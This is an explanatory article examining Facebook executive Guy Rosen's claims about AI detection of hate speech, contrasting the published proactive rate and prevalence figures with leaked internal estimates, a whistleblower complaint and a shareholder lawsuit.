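# Guy Rosen's claims about AI progress on detecting hate speech at Facebook

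## What do Facebook's hate speech figures measure?

Guy Rosen was Facebook's vice president of integrity, responsible for enforcing its rules on what people may post. Between 2019 and 2021, he reported that machine-learning systems were finding a fast-growing share of the hate speech Facebook removed, and in 2021 he also reported that users were seeing less hate speech. From December 2020, journalists reported on internal documents in which Facebook employees estimated that the company removed only about 2% to 5% of the hate speech on the platform. Rosen (2021) replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that people were misinterpreting his figures.

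Rosen joined Facebook in 2013 and became the first chief information security officer of its parent company, Meta, in 2022, according to Reuters' *Meta names Guy Rosen chief information security officer* (2022). That was his last post there. He announced his departure in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta hires Assaf Keren from Qualtrics and PayPal* (2026), and had left by early December, when mako's *אחרי 13 שנה* (2026) described him as formerly the most senior Israeli at the company.

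Facebook published its first enforcement report in May 2018. In *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time*, Rosen (2018) wrote that people often asked the company how much bad material was on the site. He expected that publishing the numbers would make Facebook more accountable and "push us to improve more quickly". He also wrote that the technology "still doesn't work that well" for hate speech, so review teams had to check what it found.

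### What counted as hate speech

In 2020 Facebook defined hate speech as "a direct attack on people based on what we call protected characteristics". This wording appears in *Armenians in Azerbaijan*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, the outside body that hears appeals against Facebook's moderation decisions. The protected characteristics were race, ethnicity, caste, national origin, religious affiliation, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, and serious disease or disability. An attack could be a slur, violent or dehumanizing language, a claim that a group is inferior, or a call to exclude or segregate it. In August 2020, Facebook added caricatures in blackface and the stereotype that Jews run the world to its list of attacks, The Washington Times (2020) reported. The rules allowed people to use slurs about themselves and to repeat hate speech in order to condemn it.

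The ruling shows how much judgment it takes to apply the definition. In November 2020 a user posted photographs of churches in Baku and called Azerbaijanis "taziks", a Russian word for wash bowls that is also a pun on a slur on Facebook's internal list. The user had put punctuation between the letters, which the Oversight Board took as an attempt to hide the word from automated detection. The post was viewed more than 45,000 times before Facebook removed it, and the board upheld the removal. Some members thought deletion was disproportionate, and one minority view was that the word was offensive but not dehumanizing.

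Facebook also kept changing its hate speech rule, and the change log on Meta's policy page lists eight dated versions for 2020 alone. That autumn, Facebook stopped counting "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech and restated its figures for the three preceding quarters, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*. Every figure below therefore uses Facebook's definition at the time, which may differ from how a government, a researcher or the target of a post would define hate speech.

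### What happens to a post

*Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (Rosen, 2019) describes two ways Facebook's software can catch hate speech, such as a post that compares an ethnic group to vermin. One is matching, in which the software checks whether an image or exact string of text is the same as something Facebook has already removed as hate speech. This works well on copies but doesn't catch newly worded insults.

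To assess posts with new wording, Facebook uses a classifier, a machine-learning model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. According to Rosen, the classifiers compared a post's language, reactions and comments with attacks the company had seen before. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Facebook AI researchers, explains how engineers build the text models behind such systems, though it is not an official description of Facebook's practice. Engineers first train a model on huge quantities of ordinary text with some words hidden, so that it learns to predict the missing words. Then they tune it on a much smaller set of posts that people have labelled as hateful or not. If the model covers many languages, labelled examples in one language can help it in another where examples are scarce.

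The score determines what happens to the post next. Until the second quarter of 2019, the software only passed suspicious posts to human reviewers. It then began deleting some on its own, but Rosen said it did this only for near-copies of content that reviewers had already removed and for very close matches with common attacks. Everything else the software flagged still went to a reviewer.

The product manager Arcadiy Kantor wrote in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* that Facebook ranked posts for review by how fast they were spreading, how severe the harm was and how likely a violation was. While our vermin post waits, the system may demote it, which means showing it to fewer people without removing it. Rosen explained that Facebook may also demote a post and take no further action when the software suspects hate speech but isn't confident enough to remove it.

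If the score is low, the post stays up at full reach unless a user reports it or it becomes popular enough for the system to check it again. User reports are unreliable. Kantor pointed out that people in places with low digital literacy may not know they can report a post, while others report fans of a rival sports team or spoilers for a television show.

### Precision and the removal threshold

The removal threshold is the score above which the system deletes a post without human review. Where to put it depends on precision: of the posts a system flags, the percentage that really break the rule. (Meta's *Precision* page applies the same idea to everything the company acts on, so reviewers' mistakes count there along with the software's.)

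Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier scores posts from 0 to 1 and Facebook deletes those scoring above 0.80. A thousand posts do, and 700 of them are hate speech. Precision is 70%, and Facebook has deleted 300 posts that aren't hate speech. Facebook then raises the threshold to 0.95. Only 200 posts now score high enough to be deleted, and 190 of them are hate speech, so precision rises to 95% and wrongful deletions fall to ten. But 510 hateful posts that the lower threshold would have caught are still on the site, and Facebook has to rely on reviewers and demotion to deal with them.

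Rosen defended a high threshold by arguing that a low one would hurt the people the policy exists to protect. Someone who describes being abused, or quotes an insult to condemn it, uses many of the same words as an abuser. The argument is reasonable, and it means that a low rate of automatic deletion can't by itself prove that the classifier is bad, because the rate partly reflects a choice about which mistakes to tolerate. A better classifier does make that choice easier, though, because it distinguishes abuse from posts about abuse more reliably and lets the company delete more at the same precision.

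For posts that go to reviewers, by contrast, Halevy and colleagues argue that the software should lean towards recall, catching as much of the violating content as it can and accepting false alarms, because people will make the final decision. This works only as far as there are enough reviewers to read what the software sends them.

Meta shifted this balance in 2025. In January it announced that it would wait for a user report before acting on less harmful violations, according to the digital-rights group SMEX. Meta then reported roughly half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter, while violent content and harassment on Facebook rose, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta had also rewritten some of its rules at the same time, so these changes illustrate the trade-off only roughly.

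### The four measures

Three of the measures below come from Facebook's enforcement reports. The company has never published the removal share, which appears only as an estimate in internal documents.

| Measure | What goes on top | What it is divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | Pieces of content that Facebook removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on in a quarter | Nothing (a plain count) |
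| Proactive rate | Pieces acted on that Facebook found before any user reported them | All pieces acted on |
| Removal share | Hate speech that Facebook removed | All hate speech on Facebook |
| Prevalence | Estimated views of hate speech | Estimated views of all content |

**Content actioned** measures how much enforcement Facebook carries out. Under the rules in Meta's *Content actioned*, removing a text post adds one to the total, while removing a whole post with four photos adds five. More importantly, the count can rise because people post more hate speech, because the system gets better at finding it, or because the system wrongly removes more posts. The count can also fall when enforcement improves. In the third quarter of 2022, Facebook's hate speech count fell from 13.5 million to 10.6 million, and Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) attributed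 the drop to more accurate AI.

The proactive rate, the figure that has caused the most confusion, is the percentage of the hate speech Facebook acted on that Facebook found before a user reported it. A post that software flagged counts as proactive even if a human reviewer decided to delete it. The rate leaves out hate speech that Facebook never acted on.

Rosen and Alex Schultz, Facebook's vice president of data analytics, wrote the guide to the first enforcement report, *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2018). They warned that the proactive rate leaves out violations the company "failed to detect altogether" and could fall merely because user reporting had improved. A year later, in *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards*, Rosen wrote less carefully that the metric "typically reflects how effective AI is in a particular policy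 area". Halevy and colleagues, who were researchers at Facebook, wrongly describe the proactive rate as a comparison between the violating content a system finds and the amount it misses. That is a different quantity, and a high score on it would be far more impressive.

Some smaller counting rules raise the number. Schultz and Rosen counted hate speech found by Facebook's staff together with hate speech found by its software. If a user reports a Page and a reviewer then finds hate speech on it, Facebook counts that as its own discovery unless someone had reported the specific post. Until late 2022, a post that the software detected first still counted as proactive if users reported it before Facebook acted. When Meta changed this last rule, it said the effect was minor.

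**Removal share** is the fraction of hate speech on Facebook that the company takes down. The company can easily count what it removes, but the total includes hateful posts that nobody found, so it can only estimate that total by having people label a sample of content. Facebook's internal estimates were sometimes based on posts and sometimes on views, and the two can differ greatly when a few posts get most of the views.

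**Prevalence** counts views of hate speech rather than posts. Facebook uses views because, as Schultz (2018) explained in *Hard Questions*, a piece of hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes does far more damage than one seen by ten people in half an hour. Facebook (2019) compared the measure to air-quality testing, where regulators sample the air to work out the concentration of a pollutant. A view counts whether Facebook never detected the post, was still reviewing it, or had wrongly left it up after review.

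Prevalence counts every view of hate speech equally, so a view of a mild slur weighs as much as one of a call to expel an ethnic group. Schultz conceded that Facebook had no numerical way to compare such harms. Because prevalence is an average over the whole platform, it also can't show whether the people being attacked see most of the hate speech.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined these calculations for the last quarter of 2021. In an opinion printed in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), it concluded that the company had prepared the published metrics fairly according to Meta's own criteria. The firm stated that it gave no assurance about how Meta identified or labelled the violating content.

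### An invented example

All the numbers here are made up. Suppose people put 10,000 hateful posts on Facebook in one quarter, each of them plain text, so each post counts as one piece of content. Facebook removes 400 and takes no action on the rest. Its systems found 388 of the 400 before any user reported them, and users reported the other 12 first.

Suppose Facebook removes 400 of 10,000 hateful posts, and it found 388 of those 400 before any user reported them. Content actioned is 400, and the proactive rate is 388 ÷ 400, or 97%. The removal share is 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%, which leaves 9,600 hateful posts up.

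If Facebook had removed 4,000 posts and found 3,880 of them first, the proactive rate would still be 97%, although the removal share would be ten times as high. If users had instead stopped reporting posts, the 12 they caught would have stayed on the site, and Facebook would have removed only the 388 that its systems found. The proactive rate, which is the headline figure, would have risen to 100% because Facebook missed those 12 posts, while the removal share would have fallen to 3.88%.

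Calculating prevalence also requires the number of times people viewed the posts. If people viewed the hateful posts 100,000 times in the quarter, out of 50 million views of all content, prevalence is 0.2%. If Facebook then demotes the 9,600 remaining posts so that total views of hate speech fall to 50,000, with views of all content unchanged, prevalence halves to 0.1% while the removal share stays at 4%.

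## What did Rosen claim between 2019 and 2021?

Rosen presented eight enforcement reports between May 2019 and August 2021. In the first four, he used the proactive rate and content actioned to argue that Facebook was making progress on hate speech. From November 2020 he also had a prevalence figure for hate speech, which Facebook had never published before.

The table lists the numbers as Facebook reported them at the time, starting with the quarter Rosen used as his baseline. Most are from his own posts. The baseline count comes from a Facebook timeline, *Integrity-Related Announcement Highlights*. Several of the 2019 and 2020 figures come from the data tables in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, gave the 97% figure for late 2020.

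| Quarter | Announced | Proactive rate | Content actioned | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2017 | May 2018 | 23.6% | 1.6 million | None published |
| Jan–Mar 2019 | May 2019 | 65% (later restated as 68%) | 4 million | None published |
| Jul–Sep 2019 | Nov 2019 | 80% | 7 million | None published |
| Oct–Dec 2019 | May 2020 | 80.2% | 5.7 million | None published |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | May 2020 | 88.8% | 9.6 million | None published |
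| Apr–Jun 2020 | Aug 2020 | 94.5% | 22.5 million | None published |
| Jul–Sep 2020 | Nov 2020 | About 95% | 22.1 million | 0.10%–0.11% |
| Oct–Dec 2020 | Feb 2021 | 97% | 26.9 million | 0.07%–0.08% |
| Jan–Mar 2021 | May 2021 | About 97% | 25.2 million | 0.05%–0.06% |
| Apr–Jun 2021 | Aug 2021 | No hate speech figure in Rosen's post | 31.5 million | 0.05% |

Calculations from the table show that the proactive rate rose because Facebook found more content itself, not because users reported less. Users were the first to report about 1.2 million of the 1.6 million pieces Facebook acted on in the last quarter of 2017, and about 1.2 million of 22.5 million in the second quarter of 2020. The number Facebook found first rose from under 400,000 to more than 21 million. Rosen was right that the company was finding far more than before, but these figures don't measure how much it still missed or how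 many of the extra removals were mistakes.

### The proactive rate as a measure of AI

In May 2019 Rosen wrote that Facebook now detected 65% of the hate speech it removed, up from 24% just over a year earlier. He correctly gave the figure as a share of the content Facebook removed, but wrote in the same post that the rate "typically reflects how effective AI is".

That claim goes further than the figure supports, because the rate excludes hate speech that Facebook missed. The rate does show how far Facebook's own detection had overtaken user reports as the source of removals, which was a real achievement for software that had previously found less than a quarter of the removed posts.

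Rosen qualified his claims in the same post, writing that the company cared most about how often people saw violating content, and that prevalence described how much "we haven't identified yet". The post gave prevalence estimates for nudity, graphic violence and some other categories, but not for hate speech. Facebook published its first estimate for hate speech 18 months later.

In November 2019 Rosen reported that the rate had climbed to 80%, "from 68% in our last report", but the last report had put it at 65%. Plumb (2019), who led policy analysis at Facebook, explained that the company had found a fault in how it logged enforcement actions, particularly when several occurred within a few milliseconds, and had therefore corrected its figures for the three quarters to March 2019. The correction reduced the latest reported improvement from 15 points to 12.

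Rosen repeated the sentence about AI effectiveness on that month's press call, just after describing prevalence as "perhaps our most important metric" (Facebook, *Nov 13 Press Call Transcript*, 2019). He made both statements again on the May 2020 call, when he still had no hate speech prevalence figure to report.

### Automatic deletion

Facebook also disclosed in the November 2019 report that, since the second quarter of that year, its software had been deleting near-copies and very close matches without human review. Rosen wrote that Facebook did this only "in select instances", that the systems had learned from hundreds of thousands of examples or more, and that staff routinely checked the automatic removals. He also acknowledged that the software would make mistakes.

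Facebook soon relied more heavily on automation. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* (Rosen, 2020), Rosen announced plans to remove more posts automatically so that reviewers could focus on cases that needed more context. He said on the call that the company could use automated removal when the technology was "very confident" that a post broke the rules (transcript in Facebook, 2020). That November, Kantor wrote that Facebook often used AI to act on "the straightforward cases", including ones that users had reported.

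The proactive rate covers only posts Facebook acted on, so posts that the software flagged but no reviewer reached didn't count. If the software then deletes such posts itself, both the proactive rate and content actioned rise, even if the classifier is no better at recognizing hate speech and Facebook has only become more willing to act on its scores. Facebook might be more willing because the classifier improved, but readers can't tell from the published numbers whether it did.

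### The jump in 2020

In a May 2020 post, Rosen wrote that the proactive rate was almost 90%, up nearly 20 points in a year. He credited expanding detection to more languages and improving the existing systems. He also wrote that better detection had "helped us remove more violating content so fewer people saw it". Facebook had published nothing that would let a reader check whether fewer people saw hate speech.

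The largest increase came in the next quarter. Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the proactive rate had risen from 89% to 95% and content actioned from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. He attributed this to more automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and better detection in English during the first quarter, followed by further automation in English, Spanish and Burmese.

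This happened while Facebook was short of reviewers. It had sent them home in March because of the pandemic, and although many were working again, it couldn't always offer users an appeal against a removal. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had said on the May call that the company had also temporarily stopped sampling and labelling content for measurement. So appeals and sampling, two of the usual ways to notice errors, were weaker in the quarter when removals rose most. Rosen disclosed the shortage of reviewers and the reduced appeals, and promised an outside audit of the figures, starting in 2021.

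Journalists drew different conclusions from the August numbers. Fortune (2020) presented the rise as a sign that people were posting more hate, while quoting Rosen's explanation that it was "largely driven by an increase in proactive technology detection". Axios' *Facebook steps up hate speech crackdown, removing 22.5 million posts in Q2* (2020) said that automated systems had caught 95% of all hate speech on Facebook's platforms before users saw it. In fact, the 95% was a share of only the hate speech Facebook removed, and the company had found those posts before anyone reported them, when many people could already have seen them. Rosen hadn't written what Axios reported, but his August post used the term "proactive detection rate" without defining it.

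### The first prevalence figure

In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, Rosen (2020) finally gave a prevalence figure for hate speech of 0.10% to 0.11%, or 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views. Kantor explained that reviewers in different languages and regions had labelled the sample behind it. Rosen reported that Facebook had acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech, slightly fewer than in the previous quarter, with a proactive rate of about 95%. He credited investment in AI with helping the company remove more hate speech and find more of it before users reported it.

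Speaking to reporters that day, Rosen qualified his claims more clearly than he had before. AdExchanger's *Facebook Used AI To Identify 95% Of The Hate Speech It Removed* quotes him as saying that, of the content Facebook removed as hate speech, "95% of it was first detected by our systems". The article then paraphrases him as acknowledging that the real question is what the company has missed, which fits his next quoted sentence, "That's where prevalence comes in". He called the enforcement figures "indications of the progress we have made on catching harmful content", a more modest description than the one he had used since May 2019.

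Before the first press reports on the internal estimates came in December, Rosen was already telling reporters that the proactive rate left out what Facebook missed. So the similar defence he made that month and again in October 2021 wasn't invented under pressure.

Prevalence only partly answers the question he raised, because missed posts that hardly anyone views barely affect it. On the February 2021 call, Rosen said that prevalence mattered because it captured "not what we took down but what we missed" (Facebook, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021*, 2021; the transcript actually covers the last quarter of 2020). In May he added, more exactly, that it captured what people ultimately saw.

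### Two accounts of progress in 2021

Two executives made the February 2021 announcements, and they emphasized different things. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*, Rosen led with the fall in hate speech prevalence to between 0.07% and 0.08%, which he attributed mainly to changes in News Feed. He attributed the rise in content actioned to 26.9 million partly to better technology in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. He didn't give a proactive rate for hate speech.

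On the same day, Schroepfer (2021), in *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection*, wrote that of the hate speech taken down from Facebook, automated systems had spotted 97% before any human flagged it. He called the rise from 24% in late 2017 "a pace of improvement that we rarely see" in technology deployed so widely. In the full text, which Facebook (2021) published on its AI blog, he contrasted this pace with the decades it took to cure diseases and make cars safer. He conceded that machines still struggled with words that are harmless in one culture and hateful in another. But he never mentioned prevalence, and he treated the proactive rate as a direct measure of how good the technology had become. His claim was much bolder than any Rosen made that day, and it rested on the proactive rate, the weaker of the two measures.

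In May 2021, Facebook (2021) again reported the proactive rate alongside prevalence, at about 97% and 0.05% to 0.06% respectively, while content actioned fell to 25.2 million. In its *Q1 2021 Snapshot Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2021), the company added that it was acting on ten times as much hate speech per quarter as in early 2018.

In the transcript of that month's press call, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q1 2021* (2021), Rachel Gilmore of Global News asked how many posts people put on Facebook and Instagram in total, and what portion were misinformation or hate speech. Monika Bickert, who led the team that wrote Facebook's content rules, replied that she had no numbers to give. When a BBC reporter asked when software would take over from moderators, Rosen said that the work would "always be a combination of people and technology".

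In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021*, Rosen (2021) then reported the highest count so far, 31.5 million pieces of hate speech, with prevalence down to 0.05%. He wrote that removals on Facebook and Instagram had grown more than fifteenfold since reporting began. This time he credited detection as well as News Feed ranking for the fall in prevalence.

### The AI systems Facebook credited

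These announcements name four systems, mostly in Schroepfer's posts. The earliest two were in use by late 2019. XLM and its successor XLM-R are multilingual language models, which can apply what they learn from labelled English examples to other languages. Schroepfer said on the May 2021 call that the gains were generally largest where data was scarcest. In Facebook's *Community Standards report* (2019), he wrote that Facebook was proactively detecting hate speech in 40 languages.

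Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE) deals with posts whose meaning depends on several parts together. Facebook's older classifiers examined a photo, its caption and the comments separately. Schroepfer's example of what they missed was a picture of a skunk with the words "you smell great today". Neither the picture nor the words are insulting alone. WPIE turns the whole post into one numerical representation that classifiers for many rules can use. Its training method also stops easy examples from dominating, so the model learns more from difficult ones.

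The other two systems came later, and Schroepfer described both in a November 2020 post (Facebook, 2020). Linformer reduces the computation needed to run large language models. A standard model of this type compares every word with every other word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linformer uses an approximation that only roughly doubles it. That made it practical to run more capable models on Facebook's volume of posts in close to real time.

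Rosen mentioned RIO, the Reinforced Integrity Optimizer, in August 2021 when he explained the rise in removals. Engineers normally tune a classifier on a fixed set of labelled posts and find out only after deployment whether it works as well on the live site. RIO instead uses results from the live site to select training examples and adjust the model, and it concentrates on hate speech that the existing classifiers had missed.

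Linformer and RIO were introduced too late to explain the proactive rate's climb from 24%. Schroepfer told reporters that Facebook put Linformer into production in October 2020 and RIO in November, but the rate had already reached 94.5% in the second quarter of that year. Both systems may have contributed to the later rise in removals. XLM, WPIE and the spread of automatic deletion are more plausible causes of the earlier gains. Schroepfer did not say how much each had contributed, and in February 2021 he described the progress as the work of "a whole package of AI technologies".

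## Do the internal documents contradict the claims?

The internal estimates are compatible with the figures Rosen published. Of the hate speech it removed, Facebook could find 97% before anyone reported it and still remove under 5% of all the hate speech on the site, as the example with 10,000 posts showed. But the estimates undermine his May 2019 statement that the proactive rate "typically reflects how effective AI is".

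### The estimates

The estimates became public through two leaks. In December 2020, BuzzFeed News obtained a departing Facebook data scientist's farewell post. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had worked on civic integrity, gave internal documents to US regulators and The Wall Street Journal. Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) summarizes the Journal's findings from those documents.

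The oldest estimate dates from 2019, when a senior engineer wrote that Facebook acted against only about 2% of hate speech. He thought the company could do ten times better, but that without a major change in strategy it would be "very difficult to improve this beyond 10-20%" in the short to medium term. He also doubted that Facebook would ever have a model that caught most of the harm in sensitive areas.

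The data scientist who left in December 2020 had spent two years at the company, on a team that dealt with violence and incitement. In the farewell post, the data scientist estimated that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech people posted, including what human moderators deleted. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, quotes a longer passage containing the same sentence. The passage calls 5% optimistic and says that earlier, "more rigorous" estimates were closer to 3%. For violence and incitement, it puts the share deleted at about 0.6%.

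An internal document from March 2021 estimated that Facebook "may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement, "despite being the best in the world at it". CBS News' *Whistleblower*, the transcript of Haugen's first television interview, quotes the passage. CNN traced the figure to a document about "problematic non-violating narratives", meaning harmful storylines that don't break Facebook's rules.

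| Date | Written by | Estimate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A senior engineer | About 2% | "Hate speech on the platform"; views, according to Ars Technica |
| December 2020 | A departing data scientist | Under 5%, perhaps nearer 3% | Hate speech posted, with human moderators' deletions included |
| March 2021 | Unnamed staff | 3–5% | "Hate"; views, according to Ars Technica |
| Date unknown | Unnamed staff, on Afghanistan | 0.23% | Hate speech posted in that country |

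The 2020 and 2021 figures are probably the same estimates repeated, because the farewell post contained 3%, 5% and 0.6%, and the same three numbers appear in a separate document about three months later. If so, the range of 3% to 5% combines an older, more careful estimate with a newer, rougher one. Ars Technica presents this range as a rise from 2% two years earlier. Facebook may well have improved in that time, but these numbers are too imprecise to show it.

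### Posts or views?

According to Ars Technica, the posts that Facebook's AI removed accounted for 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. The passages from Haugen's documents refer to hate speech "on the platform" or "posted to Facebook", which sounds like a share of posts. ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* also describes the Journal's finding that way. The accounts also differ on who removed the posts. The farewell post included removals by human moderators, while Ars Technica mentions only the AI.

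A share of views is harder to interpret than a share of posts. If Facebook deletes a post within seconds, almost nobody has viewed it, so counting only actual views would give the company hardly any credit for its fastest deletions. A fairer calculation would estimate how many views each deletion prevented. Facebook's staff made such estimates; the farewell post mentions a colleague who had found a way to prevent another 500,000 views a day of English-language hate content in the United States. It isn't known whether the 3–5% figure was calculated this way.

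In Ars Technica's outline of the method, Facebook ran its AI tools on a sample of posts, had human moderators check the tools' accuracy, and used the result to estimate how much hate speech the tools missed across the platform. The estimate depends on how well the sample represents Facebook and on what the moderators consider hateful, so the difference between 3% and 5% shouldn't be given much weight, but such errors are far too small to explain the difference between 5% and 95%.

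The figure for Afghanistan is much lower. An internal report called the "action rate" for hate speech there "worryingly low at 0.23 per cent", or roughly one hateful post in 435. Ars Technica reports that Facebook had no dictionary of slurs in the country's languages. Another document, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, describes anti-Muslim content, much of which Facebook never flagged or acted on because it had no Hindi or Bengali classifiers. The proactive rate doesn't count posts that Facebook never acted on, so the worldwide figure could stay at 95% however little the company removed in languages its software didn't cover.

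### Rosen's objection to the 5% figure

After BuzzFeed News published its article, Rosen replied that the data scientist's calculation "incorrectly compares views and content". The data scientist had already said in the farewell post that this point didn't change the conclusion.

The data scientist's full working isn't public, but published figures give almost the same answer. The post estimated that one in every 1,000 pieces of content was hate speech, or 5 million of the 5 billion pieces people posted each day. Facebook had just reported that it acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020. This is a reconstruction of the sum:

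- 5 billion pieces a day × 0.1% = 5 million hateful pieces a day
- 5 million × 92 days = 460 million hateful pieces a quarter
- 22.1 million ÷ 460 million = 4.8%

If this was the method, Rosen was right about the flaw. The 0.1% matches Facebook's prevalence figure for that quarter, which is a share of views, while the 22.1 million is a count of pieces of content. Combining them assumes that a hateful post gets as many views as an average post.

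If hateful posts get twice the average number of views, half as many would produce the same prevalence. That would mean 230 million hateful posts a quarter, with Facebook acting on 9.6% of them. If they get half the average, there would be 920 million, and Facebook would be acting on 2.4%. Hateful posts could get more or fewer views than average, because provocative posts tend to spread but Facebook demotes posts it suspects of being hateful.

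Facebook could have been removing half of all hate speech only if hateful posts got more than ten times the average number of views, and 95% only if they got nearly twenty times the average. So Rosen's objection makes the 5% figure less certain, but it doesn't make it plausible that Facebook removed most hate speech.

The calculation also has smaller problems. A total based on views leaves out posts that Facebook deleted before anyone saw them, but adding all 22.1 million pieces to the 460 million only lowers the share to 4.6%. The 22.1 million also includes mistaken removals and posts that Facebook covered with a warning, so the company deleted fewer than 22.1 million hateful posts. Facebook could have settled the argument by publishing its own estimate of the removal share.

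### Did fewer user reports inflate the proactive rate?

Another charge is that Facebook raised the proactive rate by discouraging users from reporting posts. According to Ars Technica, the Journal found that Facebook deliberately made reporting harder in 2019 and changed its software in a way that led it to ignore more of the reports it received. Facebook did this partly to cut the cost of reviewing hate speech by 15%. It spent $104 million on human moderation that year, three-quarters of it on people who answered user reports. An author of an internal report on the changes later wrote, "We may have moved the needle too far." Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, said the company had since removed some of the obstacles.

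Suppose Facebook removes 100 hateful posts, 80 of which it found first and 20 of which users reported first. The proactive rate is 80%. If the company makes reporting so tedious that users report only ten, and the other ten stay up, the rate rises to 89% (80 ÷ 90). The software hasn't improved, and ten more hateful posts are on the site. If the software eventually finds those ten, the rate rises to 90%, although it found them later than users would have.

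This effect can explain only a small part of the increase Rosen reported. Even if easier reporting had doubled the 1.2 million pieces that users reported first in the second quarter of 2020, the proactive rate would have been about 90% instead of 94.5%, still far above the 24% of late 2017.

### Haugen's complaint

Haugen left Facebook in May 2021 after copying tens of thousands of pages of internal research. That September her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US public companies tell investors. One complaint alleged that Facebook had misled investors by boasting that it proactively removed over 90% of identified hate speech, when its own records showed that it removed as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech.

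The complaint had to show more than a gap between two percentages. Just Security explains that the false impression must also be material, meaning important enough to affect investors' decisions. The complaint pointed out that Facebook had cited its proactive rate when it urged shareholders to reject a proposal, which it called "unnecessary", for a review of how it handled false and divisive content. This is a fair example of the company using the rate to address how much harmful content remained, which the rate doesn't measure.

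Just Security also reports that the complaint cited Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that Facebook removed about 94% of hate speech. That number is close to the proactive rate for spring 2020, so either Zuckerberg or someone summarizing him had dropped the words "of what we remove". Just Security found the complaint's figures hard to compare because Facebook's executives and researchers had framed them differently.

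The complaint has no known outcome. The SEC told CBS News that it doesn't comment on whether an investigation exists. In April 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Meta how many SEC investigations it had faced. Grassley (2026) wrote to Meta again in July 2026, saying it still hadn't fully answered.

### What a court decided

Shareholders made similar allegations in a lawsuit that named Rosen among the defendants, and a judge dismissed the claims about hate speech in September 2024. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) covers statements from April to October 2021, including "Today we proactively detect about 97% of hate speech content we remove."

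The shareholders relied partly on the March 2021 estimate. The court objected that they hadn't said who wrote the document or what it had analysed. It added that the 3–5% figure, even if considered, didn't contradict Meta's statements that it was working to reduce hate speech and that prevalence had fallen.

They also cited an internal analysis according to which users had reported 98% of hate speech and Facebook had found only 2% proactively. If that described Facebook as a whole in 2021, it would contradict the 97% figure. But the court again had no date, author or description of the data. The quoted text uses the spelling "per cent", as the Afghanistan report does, so it may come from that report and describe only Afghanistan. That is a guess from a small clue, but it would explain why the two figures differ so much.

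The ruling gives Rosen only limited support. It came before any trial, when the court was deciding whether the shareholders' allegations met the unusually detailed standard US law sets for securities fraud cases. The court also dismissed a claim over a much less precise company statement, "we catch the vast majority" of hate speech "before anyone reports it to us", because the undated analysis wasn't enough to disprove it. The court didn't find that this statement was true, and Rosen's sentence of May 2019 fell outside the period in dispute. Other parts of the suit, about Instagram's effects on teenagers and special treatment for prominent users, survived. The shareholders' lawyers say in BLB&G's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation* that these parts are in discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other.

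### Rosen's reply and his critics

In October 2021, after the Journal's report, Rosen denied that Facebook had deliberately misrepresented its progress. He didn't dispute the 3–5% estimate, but argued that "focusing just on content removals is the wrong way" to judge the company, because Facebook also demotes probable hate speech and stops recommending Groups, Pages and people that regularly post it. He preferred to judge the work by prevalence.

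His point about removals is valid, within limits. A post that the software recognizes but only demotes counts as a failure in the removal share. Kissane overlooks this when she multiplies 95% by 5% and concludes that Facebook's AI identifies at most 4.75% of hate speech. That figure is the share that the company both found first and acted on, and the software may have recognized much more. In the farewell post, the data scientist wrote that Facebook's approach of training a classifier and letting it delete posts "at 95% precision" was "never going to make much of a dent". That criticism applies to the high removal threshold as much as to the classifier.

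Rosen wrote that the proactive rate measures how good the technology is "at finding content before people report it to us" and "doesn't tell us what we are missing". This description is accurate and much narrower than what he wrote in May 2019.

Several critics concluded that Facebook had misled people with true numbers. Ranking Digital Rights, a group that grades technology companies on their policies, compared the public and internal figures. Rochefort and Rogoff, in *Cross-checking Facebook*, called them "not technically contradictory" but saw them as part of a longstanding strategy of obscuring and omitting information. That conclusion doesn't fit well with the article's subtitle, which includes the phrase "Five Lies". Kissane is harsher and calls the practice a "shell game". She also cites a 2021 critique in Wired that had already criticized the arithmetic in detail.

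The critics' best evidence is how often experienced reporters misunderstood the number. In November 2020, Kahn (2020) wrote in Fortune, in *Facebook's A.I. is getting better at finding malicious content*, that Facebook's systems could automatically flag more than 94% of hate speech on its sites. Kissane collected four similar errors from that year, in Fast Company, Ars Technica, Axios and Bloomberg. Fast Company wrote that Facebook detected and removed 95% of hate content "before anyone sees it". Critics also misdescribed the number. Kissane writes that Facebook finds the posts before users see them, a mistake Axios had made in August 2020. Rochefort and Rogoff describe the 95% as the share of system-identified posts that Facebook removes, which is yet another quantity.

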